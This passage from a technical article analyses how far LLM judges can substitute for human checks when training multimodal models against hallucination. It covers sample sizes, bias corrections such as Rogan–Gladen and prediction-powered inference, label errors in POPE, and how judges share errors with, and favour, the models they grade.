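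An equal split between the groups would require about 1,200 checks. Equal splits suit other purposes, such as getting similar precision at every level of the judge's output. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds? (2026)* spread 135 items for each score evenly over nine models and over the judge's output levels for this reason.

The cost rises as the student improves if the judge's error rates stay the same. With error-conditional agreement at 60% and the false rejection rate at 3.75%, the approximate numbers of checks are:

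| Student's error rate | Random sample | Random sample with weights | Best split with weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1,845 | 940 | 876 |
| 10% | 3,690 | 2,390 | 1,970 |
| 5% | 7,380 | 5,690 | 4,160 |

Wrong answers become rare among the accepted ones, so people spend most of their time confirming right answers. Choosing the best split also requires a guess at u and v, which a small pilot sample can supply.

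Successful training doesn't always increase the number of human checks needed, because it can change error-conditional agreement. In the earlier example, removing half of the errors that judge B rejects raised this agreement to 75%. The best split then requires only about 650 checks, because a sample estimates a share near 0% or 100% more precisely than one near 50%.

Dividing the accepted answers into smaller groups can help when errors cluster in some of those groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges (2026)* stratifies its estimates because a judge's error rates can vary across regions of the output space. For a visual judge, the groups might be questions about objects, attributes and counts. A developer could also have humans check a larger share of the answers on which another model disagrees with the judge, as long as they also check some on which all the models agree.

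These figures treat each answer as independent. Ten claims from one paragraph about one image provide less information than ten claims about different images, so the developer should sample images and calculate the margin of error from the variation between images.

### Correcting the judge's acceptance rate

The developer also needs to know the student's true accuracy during training, to see whether hallucination is still falling. Judge B's acceptance rate of 89% overstates the student's accuracy of 80%. The developer can use the human-verified subset to correct the acceptance rate without checking the whole pool.

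The Rogan–Gladen correction comes from medical screening, where an imperfect test produces a biased estimate of how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* derives it from the two ways in which a judge can accept an answer. Let θ be the student's true accuracy, e the error-conditional agreement and f the false rejection rate. The judge accepts a share 1−f of the right answers and a share e of the wrong ones, so

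$$A = \theta(1-f) + (1-\theta)e$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{A-e}{1-e-f}$$

For judge B this is (0.89 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60 − 0.0375) = 0.29/0.3625 = 0.80. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw acceptance rate overestimates accuracy when true accuracy is below e/(e+f) and underestimates it when true accuracy is above that threshold. For judge B, the threshold is a student accuracy of about 94%.

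Dividing by a small J magnifies mistakes in the other numbers. If people estimated judge B's error-conditional agreement as 65% instead of 60%, the corrected accuracy would be 77% instead of 80%. With very few labels, the result can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating? (2026)* applied the correction to models that recommend items missing from a catalog. On one dataset, people had found only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

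Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. *Prediction-Powered Inference (2023)* starts from a model's predictions on a large pool and measures their bias on a small sample with trustworthy labels. For the student's accuracy, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = A_{\text{pool}} + (\hat\theta_{\text{lab}} - A_{\text{lab}})$$

where the terms in parentheses are the share of labeled answers that people found right and the share that the judge accepted. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen answers and find 158 right, while the judge accepts 176 of them. The judge's bias in this sample is 9 points, so the estimate is 0.89 + (0.79 − 0.88) = 0.80.

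*PPI++ (2023)* adds a parameter λ that controls how much the verdicts count:

$$\hat\theta = \hat\theta_{\text{lab}} + \lambda(A_{\text{pool}} - A_{\text{lab}})$$

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the previous formula. For a large pool, the most precise estimate comes from setting λ to the covariance between the verdict and the truth, divided by the variance of the verdict. For judge B, λ is then about 0.59 and the estimate is 79.6%.

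With 200 randomly chosen labels and judge B's error rates, the margin of error is about 5.5 points for the human labels alone, 4.9 for PPI++, and 11 for Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the labeled answers were right. Lee and colleagues tested their version of it with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between answers, and it was never more precise than human labels alone. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, it was more precise with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. By their formula, a judge that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to help.

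The developer can also use a stronger model as a fallible predictor, running it over the whole pool and using the human labels to measure its bias, as with the judge's verdicts. If the stronger model shares many of the judge's errors, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

### Error rates measured on another student

Reusing the same labels for every student would save a lot of work. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased when a new student has a different accuracy, provided the judge still accepts the same fraction of right answers and the same fraction of wrong ones. Shared errors break this condition because the fraction of wrong answers the judge accepts depends on which mistakes the student makes.

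A second student is also 80% accurate, but its errors are independent of judge B's. Judge B is wrong on 15% of questions, so it accepts 15% of this student's errors, rejects 15% of its right answers, and accepts 71% of its answers overall. Correcting this figure with the judge's error rates on the first student gives an estimated accuracy of (0.71 − 0.60)/0.3625, or 30%. Using the judge's error rates on the second student to correct the first student's figure gives (0.89 − 0.15)/0.70, or 106%. The students are equally accurate, so the judge's error rates differ between them only because their errors overlap differently with the judge's.

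The same thing can happen to one student during training. At the 12% plateau calculated earlier for judge B, the judge accepts 97% of the answers, although only 88% are right. With the error rates from before training, Rogan–Gladen gives an accuracy of 102%, which would mean the student no longer hallucinates.

In this case, plain prediction-powered inference with the old labels would still give the right estimate, 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88. The judge's bias was 9 points before training, and it stays the same because the shared errors and false rejections do not change. If training added new shared errors, this estimate would be wrong too. Each correction assumes that something stays constant, and only new labels can confirm that it did.

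Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared error rates on real answers to text-only questions. The students were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The estimates of this difference were:

| Judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ with labels for each student |
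|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −33.0 points | +14.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −21.8 points | +13.7 points |

Shared Rogan–Gladen put the weaker student far ahead, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference. Gemma 4 was much worse at judging Gemma 3 than at judging Qwen 2.5, as expected if related models share errors. But Mistral Large showed a similar gap, so the relationship between Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 can't be the whole explanation.

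Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each student before sharing labels, but this safeguard is imperfect. On mathematics questions, J did not differ significantly between the two students under either judge, yet shared Rogan–Gladen still gave Qwen 2.5 a clear lead when the students were practically tied.

The differences are not always large. In the study of recommendation models, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed, but its net bias was almost the same for that model (−0.041) as for the others (−0.039). Net bias can hide errors in opposite directions, though. Across all four models, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly canceled out. A developer comparing students should therefore report the false positive and false negative rates for each one.

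### The limit on what a judge can save

How much human labeling could a better correction save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, across the student's answers. Even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can make human labels worth more than

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

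times their number. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the student's answers, and at least half the time, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and τ is at most 2. The judge can then at best halve the labels needed.

High agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge is useful. A judge that accepted every answer would be right exactly as often as the student, yet its verdicts wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. The theorem's condition means that the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than those of this accept-everything judge, but they can still be informative. Suppose a student gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge rejects all 100 along with 100 right answers. The student and the judge are both 90% accurate, and τ is 1.8.

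The result depends on several assumptions:

- People label a uniformly random sample of the answers.
- The estimator is unbiased for every possible set of error rates.
- The method uses only the verdicts and the labels, without modeling how errors depend on the question or image.
- Both the verdict and the truth are yes or no. Dorner and colleagues also prove a version for judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference.

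Judge B is slightly outside the theorem's condition because its verdicts are 85% accurate, while the student's answers are 80% accurate. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to a judge whose error rate is ε times the student's, for which τ is at most 2/ε, or about 2.7 here. The actual values are much lower, at 1.27 for judge B and 1.61 for judge A. The two judges are equally accurate, but judge B saves fewer labels because the errors it shares with the student make its verdicts less correlated with the truth.

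At the plateau this link nearly disappears, because judge B accepts all the remaining errors and the only answers it rejects are right. The value of τ is then about 1.004, so 200 labels are worth about 201. Dorner and colleagues prove that τ can't exceed 1.125 if the judge grades yes/no questions by comparing the student's answers with its own and the student is right on every question the judge gets right.

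In the experiments, using a judge rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half (τ > 2). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, τ exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped, but τ stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

Dorner and colleagues also suggest that a judge may get around the limit if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if the developer has enough data to train a specialized judge. Stratified sampling may also help if the judge is better than the student on some kinds of question. But when they split MMLU into its 57 subjects, the gain exceeded a factor of two in only six subjects with Claude judging GPT-4, and in only one with Llama 3.1 405B judging GPT-4.

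The theorem concerns the student's accuracy, so it does not limit the savings for error-conditional agreement, where the weights reduced the number of checks from 1,845 to 876. Knowing the verdict for the whole pool helps there because the verdict is part of what error-conditional agreement measures.

### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, which is risky. POPE, a widely used test of object hallucination, has questions about whether a given object is in a photograph, with answers taken from an older human-annotated dataset. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the test's 500 images. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. The original annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle and overlooked people in the background. The ambiguous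 cases included teddy bears, which may or may not count as bears. After the corrections, the model that had ranked first on POPE's main score fell to tenth of 17.

Label errors matter most among answers that appear wrong. *SpecLook (2026)* examined 234 answers that POPE's labels marked as wrong, all given by a visual system after a single look at the image. With corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were ambiguous, and only 56 were clearly wrong. *DASH (2025)* relabeled the images behind models' remaining false positives on POPE and found 22.6% of them ambiguous. A developer who calculated error-conditional agreement from the original labels would mostly be measuring how often the judge accepts right answers.

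The bias follows from the same kind of table. Let h be the student's true error rate, α the share of right answers that people mark as wrong, and β the share of wrong answers that they mark as right. If these mistakes don't depend on the judge's verdict, the observed error-conditional agreement is

$$e_{\text{obs}} = \frac{(1-\beta)\,h\,e + \alpha(1-h)(1-f)}{(1-\beta)\,h + \alpha(1-h)}$$

When α is zero, β cancels out. Overlooked errors then reduce the number of usable cases but leave the estimate unbiased. False alarms push it upward, because most right answers are ones that the judge accepts. With β at zero and judge B's error rates, the results are:

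| Student's error rate | True value | 2% of right answers marked wrong | 5% of right answers marked wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 60% | 63% | 66% |
| 5% | 60% | 70% | 78% |

The bias grows as the student improves, because false alarms make up a larger share of the apparent errors. A developer could therefore conclude that error-conditional agreement rose during training when it stayed the same.

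Mistakes that do depend on the verdict can push the estimate the other way. In the study of recommendation models, the labeling form showed annotators the judge's verdict, which the study acknowledges can sway them toward it. If seeing judge B's approval led annotators to miss a quarter of the 120 errors it accepted, they would count only 90, and the estimate would be 90/170, or 53%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* avoids this by hiding both the judge's label and the model's identity from its experts.

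Seeing the student's answer may have a similar effect. Someone who reads "a red train with six cars" before looking at the picture may count less carefully than someone who is asked how many cars there are. For short questions, annotators can answer from the image first and see the student's answer afterwards. This is harder with a long description, because an annotator has to read a claim to check it, but one person can turn the claims into neutral questions for another to answer.

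Researchers often report agreement between annotators as evidence that labels are reliable. Fleiss's kappa measures how much several people agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning complete agreement. In *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models (2024)*, three annotators labeled responses and parts of responses and reached a kappa of 0.822. In *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models (2024)*, four annotators reached 0.958 on 100 yes/no examples. These figures come from different tasks, and neither measures how often all the annotators made the same mistake.

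Annotators may also agree less on randomly sampled model outputs, which a human-verified subset must contain. Mickus and colleagues had three people mark the hallucinated passages in each of 20,000 answers. Agreement was lowest on randomly sampled outputs and highest on answers in which people had deliberately written an error. One output contained the claim that a black sheep is grazing. All three annotators found a hallucination, but one marked the whole answer and the others marked different parts. Splitting an answer into claims before people see it reduces such disagreement.

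Clear rules settle some of the remaining cases. Mickus and colleagues count a factual claim as a hallucination if it can't be confirmed from the image, but they don't count an expression of uncertainty such as "it looks like". Where people still can't decide, the developer can calculate the estimate under both readings. Suppose the sample in the first table also contained eight ambiguous answers, six accepted and two rejected. Error-conditional agreement would then lie between 59% and 65%, depending on how those answers are counted.

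Since false alarms do more damage than overlooked errors, a second person should check every answer that the first marked as wrong, without seeing the judge's verdict. Rechecking only the answers on which the first person and the judge disagree would remove false alarms among the answers the judge accepted but keep those among the answers it rejected, so the judge would seem to catch more errors than it does.

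## How strongly do judges and students share errors in practice?

Jin and colleagues measured error-conditional agreement directly and found that models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers about medical images. That figure covers only models judging their own answers. Larger studies with many different models usually measure something related: which captions a judge scores highly, which questions two models both miss, or how often two models choose the same wrong option.

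### Judges favor their own captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multimodal judges favor particular models. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, producing 54,000 captions. Each model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

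Raw averages can't reveal favoritism, because some judges are more generous than others and some models write better captions. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.819 and Molmo gave 0.490. The researchers' method, Philautia-Eval, removes both effects in two steps. Let Φ_ij be the average score that judge j gives to model i's captions. The method first standardizes each judge's twelve averages, and then standardizes the twelve results for each captioning model:

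$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \text{mean}_j}{\text{sd}_j}, \qquad \tilde\Phi_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \text{mean}_i}{\text{sd}_i}$$

Here mean_j and sd_j are the mean and standard deviation of judge j's averages, while mean_i and sd_i are those of the standardized scores for model i's captions. The result measures how far a judge's rating of a model departs from the other judges' ratings of it. When a model judges its own captions, this value is called the philautia score.

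All twelve philautia scores were positive, with and without the reference captions. If judges had no bias toward themselves, each score would be about equally likely to be positive or negative, and all twelve would be positive only about once in 4,000 experiments. Without references, the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo to 3.03 for InternVL2.5.

The size of a philautia score is harder to interpret than its sign. Because the second step divides by the spread among judges, a score of 3 could come from a large difference in points, or from a small difference when the other eleven judges closely agreed. One extreme opinion also shrinks the other scores. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score with references was only 0.49, compared with 0.93 when LLaVA-1.5 was excluded.

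Some models also favored related models. Four of the twelve models have language models from the Qwen family, and nine of the twelve scores these four gave one another were positive. Chance alone would produce nine or more positive scores about 7% of the time, so this is only suggestive. The four don't all have the same vision encoder, which suggests that the bias comes from their language models or training data. LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors, one of which reuses the layers that connect LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder to its language model. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favored each other, and Koyama and colleagues could not determine why.

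A judge can favor a model's captions without being more likely to accept that model's errors. Suppose a judge gives five extra points to any text that resembles its own. In the training loop described earlier, the judge compares several answers from the same student, so the bonus cancels out if the answers all resemble the judge's writing equally. The bias affects these comparisons only if it favors some answers over others, and it teaches the student to hallucinate if the favored answers tend to be wrong.

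Philautia-Eval can't show how often judges approve their own mistakes, because it averages the scores of correct and incorrect captions together. Its prompt also asked judges how well each caption selected the important content, so the scores reflect more than accuracy. It does give a few examples of judges favoring their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. It gave this caption a perfect score, compared with an average of 0.761 for its own captions, while most of the other judges scored the caption below their averages. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave that caption 0.940, also above its average.

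*VIABLE* (2026), which tests judges for systems that assist visually impaired people, pairs each judge's own response with the benchmark's gold response. GPT-5.4 preferred its own in 94.2% of pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B in 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 73.3%. When the judge's response was wrong and the gold response was right, preferring its own meant accepting an error. But some of the judges' responses may have been as accurate as the gold ones, so these percentages don't measure error-conditional agreement either.

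### A model compared with itself

Repeated runs of one model give a reference point for how similar two models' errors can be, since the runs differ only in random sampling. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, had six models follow a spiral and list the eight colored dots along it in order. Each model attempted the same 300 images three times. The images had three densities, with the spiral's turns closer together at higher densities. People were at least 98.6% accurate at every density.

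In the table below, error consistency is the average kappa over pairs of runs. The middle column shows the value that density alone would produce, calculated from each model's accuracy at each density, assuming the runs are otherwise independent.

| Model | Error consistency between runs | Expected from density alone | Same wrong sequence when both runs fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.6V | 0.96 | 0.64 | 74.3% |
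| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.89 | 0.58 | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.27 | 56.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 41.7% |

Density explains part of the consistency, because every run does well on loose spirals and badly on tight ones. But all six models were more consistent than density alone can explain. They also repeated exact wrong answers far more often than random guessing would, which would rarely produce the same answer twice because eight dots can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Most of these errors were therefore systematic, and a model judging itself would tend to repeat them.

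The two runs still gave different wrong answers in 26% to 58% of the cases where both failed. A judge that traced the path again and compared the two sequences would reject those answers, even if it were the same model as the student. On this task, an error consistency of 0.6 between two different models would be close to that between two runs of Kimi-K3 or two runs of Gemini 3 Flash.

Different models can also fail in different ways. On the tightest spirals, Qwen3-VL-235B got every image wrong, and in about 80% of them its first mistake was jumping to the neighboring turn. Gemini 3 Flash failed on about half the images but made that jump first in only 3%. The two models would probably give the same wrong sequence less often than two runs of Qwen would.

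### Seventeen multimodal models

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measures shared errors between different multimodal models more directly. Bugaud scored 17 models from eight families on three sets of short-answer questions about images. VQAv2 covers everyday photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in the image, and GQA tests objects and their relations. Bugaud then correlated the models' scores question by question. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, this correlation is the phi coefficient.

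| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions | 20,001 | 5,000 | 12,578 |
| Average correlation within a family | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Average correlation across families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Independent models that the 17 are worth | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The correlations across families are high, even compared with the average of 0.39 among Kohli's nine text-only judges. But Bugaud did not control for difficulty, and these question sets mix very easy items with very hard ones. On VQAv2, all 17 models were right on 41.6% of the questions. Two models would also appear to share an error on GQA if both answered "sofa" when the key has "couch", because GQA counts only exact matches as right.

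The difference between the within-family and across-family averages is more informative than either average alone, because both kinds of pairs answered the same questions. The difference was 0.13 to 0.15 on all three sets. It may overstate the effect of belonging to the same family, because 10 of the 15 within-family pairs are between versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and three of those five versions are fine-tuned from the same 7B model. The within-family correlations also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on VQAv2, so some related pairs had errors no more correlated than those of unrelated pairs.

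### What larger text-only studies found

Studies of language models have compared many more pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and Helm. A regression then estimated how much each shared characteristic changed the same-wrong-answer rate, holding the others constant:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---:|---:|
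| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average same-wrong-answer rate | 42% | 60% |
| Rate expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Models can make the same errors even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. On Hugging Face, two such models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both missed. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than company to how often models shared wrong answers. The paper acknowledges that two accurate models may have eliminated the implausible options and been left with the same tempting one. Mistakes in the answer key may also account for a larger share of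 accurate models' apparent errors. The higher agreement between accurate models therefore doesn't prove that they have more similar weaknesses.

Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A developer who chose one to judge the other because they came from different companies would gain almost nothing.

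When the same study used leading models' answers as the key, these judges inflated the scores of less accurate models. They also underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. If a student becomes more accurate than its judge during training, the judge's score may therefore understate the student's progress.

Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge's similarity to a model affects its verdicts on that model's answers. They had 39 language models answer 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, both as multiple choice and in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those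 from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions.

Across the 39 models, the share of a model's answers that a judge accepted correlated with CAPA at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation was legitimate, since the judges were fairly accurate and accurate models resemble one another. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for all nine judges. It was generally weaker for the larger judges, falling from 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.45 for Llama-3.1-70B.

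This is the best evidence here that similarity goes with more lenient verdicts, but it doesn't measure how many extra errors the judges accepted. A judge may accept more of a similar model's answers partly because it rejects fewer right ones, as judge B does compared with judge A. Accuracy was also measured on multiple-choice questions, while the judges saw free text, so the difference in format may have affected the result. The study is observational, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making models less similar without making them less capable.

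They also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. They sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with other developers' models in its group. On two benchmarks, this average rose with accuracy. CAPA already adjusts for accuracy, and similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not the main cause. But Jo and colleagues' results show that such conclusions depend heavily on how one models difficulty. The 130 models date from 2024 or earlier, and it is not known whether the trend continued in today's much stronger multimodal models.

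### The encoder and the language model

The text-only findings probably carry over best to errors that come from language habits, such as answering "four" without counting. They provide no evidence about errors that begin in the vision encoder. Separating the two kinds of error would require varying the encoder and the language model independently and checking which errors the resulting models share. Several 2026 studies come close by changing or examining one component, but they do not measure error overlap.

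*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) changed the encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on POPE, an object hallucination benchmark. Accuracy was 82.2% with a small CLIP encoder and 86.4% with SigLIP, a stronger encoder. The encoder therefore affects hallucination, but these figures don't show how many errors the two versions shared.

A shared encoder can cause errors by failing to record visual evidence. On questions about color, material and shape, Veikherman and colleagues conservatively estimate that the evidence was present but unused in at least 77.5% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 61.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, so missing evidence can explain at most 22.5% and 39.0%. An encoder could also record the evidence in a form that language models have trouble using. Those errors would count as unused evidence even though changing the encoder might help.

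Zhang found a similar pattern in six models with several different encoders. On 83 images where blurring the relevant region hardly changed one model's output, a simple classifier detected the blur from each model's encoder vectors with 72% to 79% accuracy. Yet each model's most likely answer changed for only 2% to 11% of the images. This shows that models with different encoders can fail to respond to visual changes in the same images. It doesn't prove that the encoder vectors contained the right answer, because detecting a blur is easier than identifying what it hides.

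The encoder seems to matter more when a task depends on precise spatial detail. In Hong and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier that read the encoder's vectors at one dot could always identify that dot's color, but its accuracy at predicting the next dot along the line fell from 57.0% to 36.6% after the researchers added two nearby lines. The encoder had kept the dots' colors but lost information about how the dots connected, so a judge with the same encoder might well fail to follow the same line.

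*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compared how Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 process inputs internally and found that they extracted attributes in similar ways but differed in how they located objects and related them. It links this difference to the spatial detail that each encoder preserves, although their language models also differ. A judge with a different encoder from the student's may therefore help most with position, direction and connections, and less with familiar colors and counts that the language model can guess.

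### How much does a judge from another family help?

Bugaud's correlations allow a rough estimate. If the student has accuracy p, the judge has accuracy q, and φ is the correlation between their errors, the judge is also wrong on this share of the student's errors:

$$w = (1-q) + \varphi\sqrt{\frac{p\,q\,(1-q)}{1-p}}$$

For a student with 80% accuracy and the VQAv2 correlations, the results are:

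| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Correlation | Student's errors that the judge also gets wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same family | 80% | 0.67 | 74% |
| Different family | 80% | 0.53 | 62% |
| Different family | 75% | 0.53 | 71% |
| Different family | 90% | 0.53 | 42% |
| Independent errors | 80% | 0 | 20% |

At equal accuracy, using a judge from a different model family lowers the overlap from 74% to 62%, which removes about a fifth of the excess over independent errors. The proportion is similar for TextVQA and GQA. Question difficulty probably causes some of the remaining excess, and changing the family can't remove that part. On questions with more than two possible answers, the judge and student may give different wrong answers, so a judge that compares the student's answer with its own would accept fewer errors than the table suggests.

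In the text-only results, changing company or architecture also reduces the same-wrong-answer rate modestly. On Hugging Face, changing both removes about a third of the rate's excess over random choice. On Helm, changing the company removes about 7%. Many of the Hugging Face models are fine-tuned from a few base models, which may explain why architecture made more difference there.

A judge's accuracy can easily matter more than whether it comes from the student's model family. In the example, a different-family judge loses its advantage if it is about seven points less accurate than the same-family judge. A same-family judge with 90% accuracy makes only 100 errors on 1,000 questions, so it can share at most half of the student's 200 errors, compared with 62% for a different-family judge with 80% accuracy. The table assumes that the correlation stays the same as accuracy changes, but the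 text-only studies suggest that the correlation may rise with accuracy, which would offset some of a stronger judge's advantage.

Error correlation also depends on the particular judge and student. On VQAv2, correlations between models from different families had a standard deviation of 0.07, half the average reduction in correlation from changing families. A developer could therefore gain almost as much by testing several judges from outside the student's family and choosing one with low overlap as by leaving the family at all. It is sensible to look for a judge with a different encoder as well as a different language model, but often neither can be identified from a model's name.

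Combining judges can reduce the effect of preferences they don't share. Koyama and colleagues averaged five judges, with weights chosen to match human ratings. The combined judge had a philautia score of 0.15, compared with 1.05 to 3.03 for its members. It agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one benchmark and slightly less on another.

Errors that the judges share do not cancel in this way. By the Kish formula, five judges with an average correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than two. A panel can also get questions wrong that its best judge gets right. When Bugaud weighted all 17 models' votes by accuracy, the others outvoted the best model's right answer on 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Giving each model family one vote corrected the answer on 18% to 26% of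 these questions, but it made some right answers wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

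## What does training do with errors that the judge accepts?

Even a judge from another model family is likely to share many of its student's errors. Whether those errors persist through training depends on what the student learns from the judge's correct and incorrect verdicts. The two-judge example gives a rough prediction of the outcome, and experiments with deliberately faulty checkers show where that prediction fails.

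### A forecast from the two-judge example

Let e be the student's error rate, a the error-conditional agreement and r the false rejection rate. Suppose training corrects every error that the judge rejects and preserves every error that it accepts. Suppose it also replaces a share g of the falsely rejected right answers with wrong ones. The final error rate is then

$$e_{\text{final}} = e\,a + g\,(1-e)\,r$$

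The first term counts the errors the judge accepted, and the second counts the new errors the model learned from the judge's verdicts. The formula is only an illustration, since real training follows those verdicts less exactly.

The final error rate is 0.03 + 0.12g under judge A and 0.12 + 0.03g under judge B. The table adds a third judge that is only 75% accurate but, like A, makes errors independent of the student's:

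| | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge A (85% accurate, independent errors) | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| Judge B (85% accurate, overlapping errors) | 12% | 13.5% | 15% |
| Third judge (75% accurate, independent errors) | 5% | 15% | 25% |

If the student learns none of the false rejections, judge B leaves it with four times as many errors as judge A. If it learns all of them, it ends up giving the judge's own answers, and its error rate is 15% with either A or B. The third judge leaves the student with fewer errors than B does when g is below about 0.41, and with more when g is above that. At g = 1, training with the third judge makes the student worse than it was before.

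Substituting the earlier covariance formulas for a and r shows how much correlation matters. If q is the judge's accuracy on yes/no questions,

$$e_{\text{final}} = (1-q)\,[\,e + g(1-e)\,] + (1-g)\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,j)$$

The first term is the same for two equally accurate judges, so the one with the lower covariance is better, but its advantage shrinks in proportion to 1 − g. Correlation is therefore a good predictor only if the student rarely learns from false rejections.

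g is hard to predict before training. It should be low if the false rejections are random, because later verdicts contradict them. It should also be low if the student almost never produces a wrong alternative, because the judge then rarely has one to prefer. It should be high if the judge consistently prefers a wrong answer that the student often gives.

The first term also assumes that the judge accepts the same errors every time. If judge A accepted errors at random instead, the error rate could fall below 3%.

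### Overlap rises as the student improves

Suppose each round of training halves the number of errors that the judge rejects, and g is 0. After t rounds, error-conditional agreement is

$$a_t = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)/2^t}$$

| Round | Student's error rate, judge A | Agreement, judge A | Student's error rate, judge B | Agreement, judge B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26% | 16% | 75% |
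| 2 | 7.3% | 41% | 14% | 86% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 59% | 13% | 92% |

Neither judge has changed. After three rounds, judge A's agreement is close to what judge B's was at the start, although A's student now makes only a quarter of its initial errors. High agreement can therefore mean either a poor judge or a nearly finished run. The correlation, phi, also rises over these rounds, from 0.63 to 0.84 for judge B and from 0 to 0.28 for judge A, whose errors were initially independent of the student's.

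Multiplying the student's error rate by the agreement gives the share of all answers that are accepted errors, which stays at 3% for judge A and 12% for judge B. A developer who records the error rate and the agreement at each checkpoint can therefore see whether accepted errors are becoming more common or rejected errors are disappearing.

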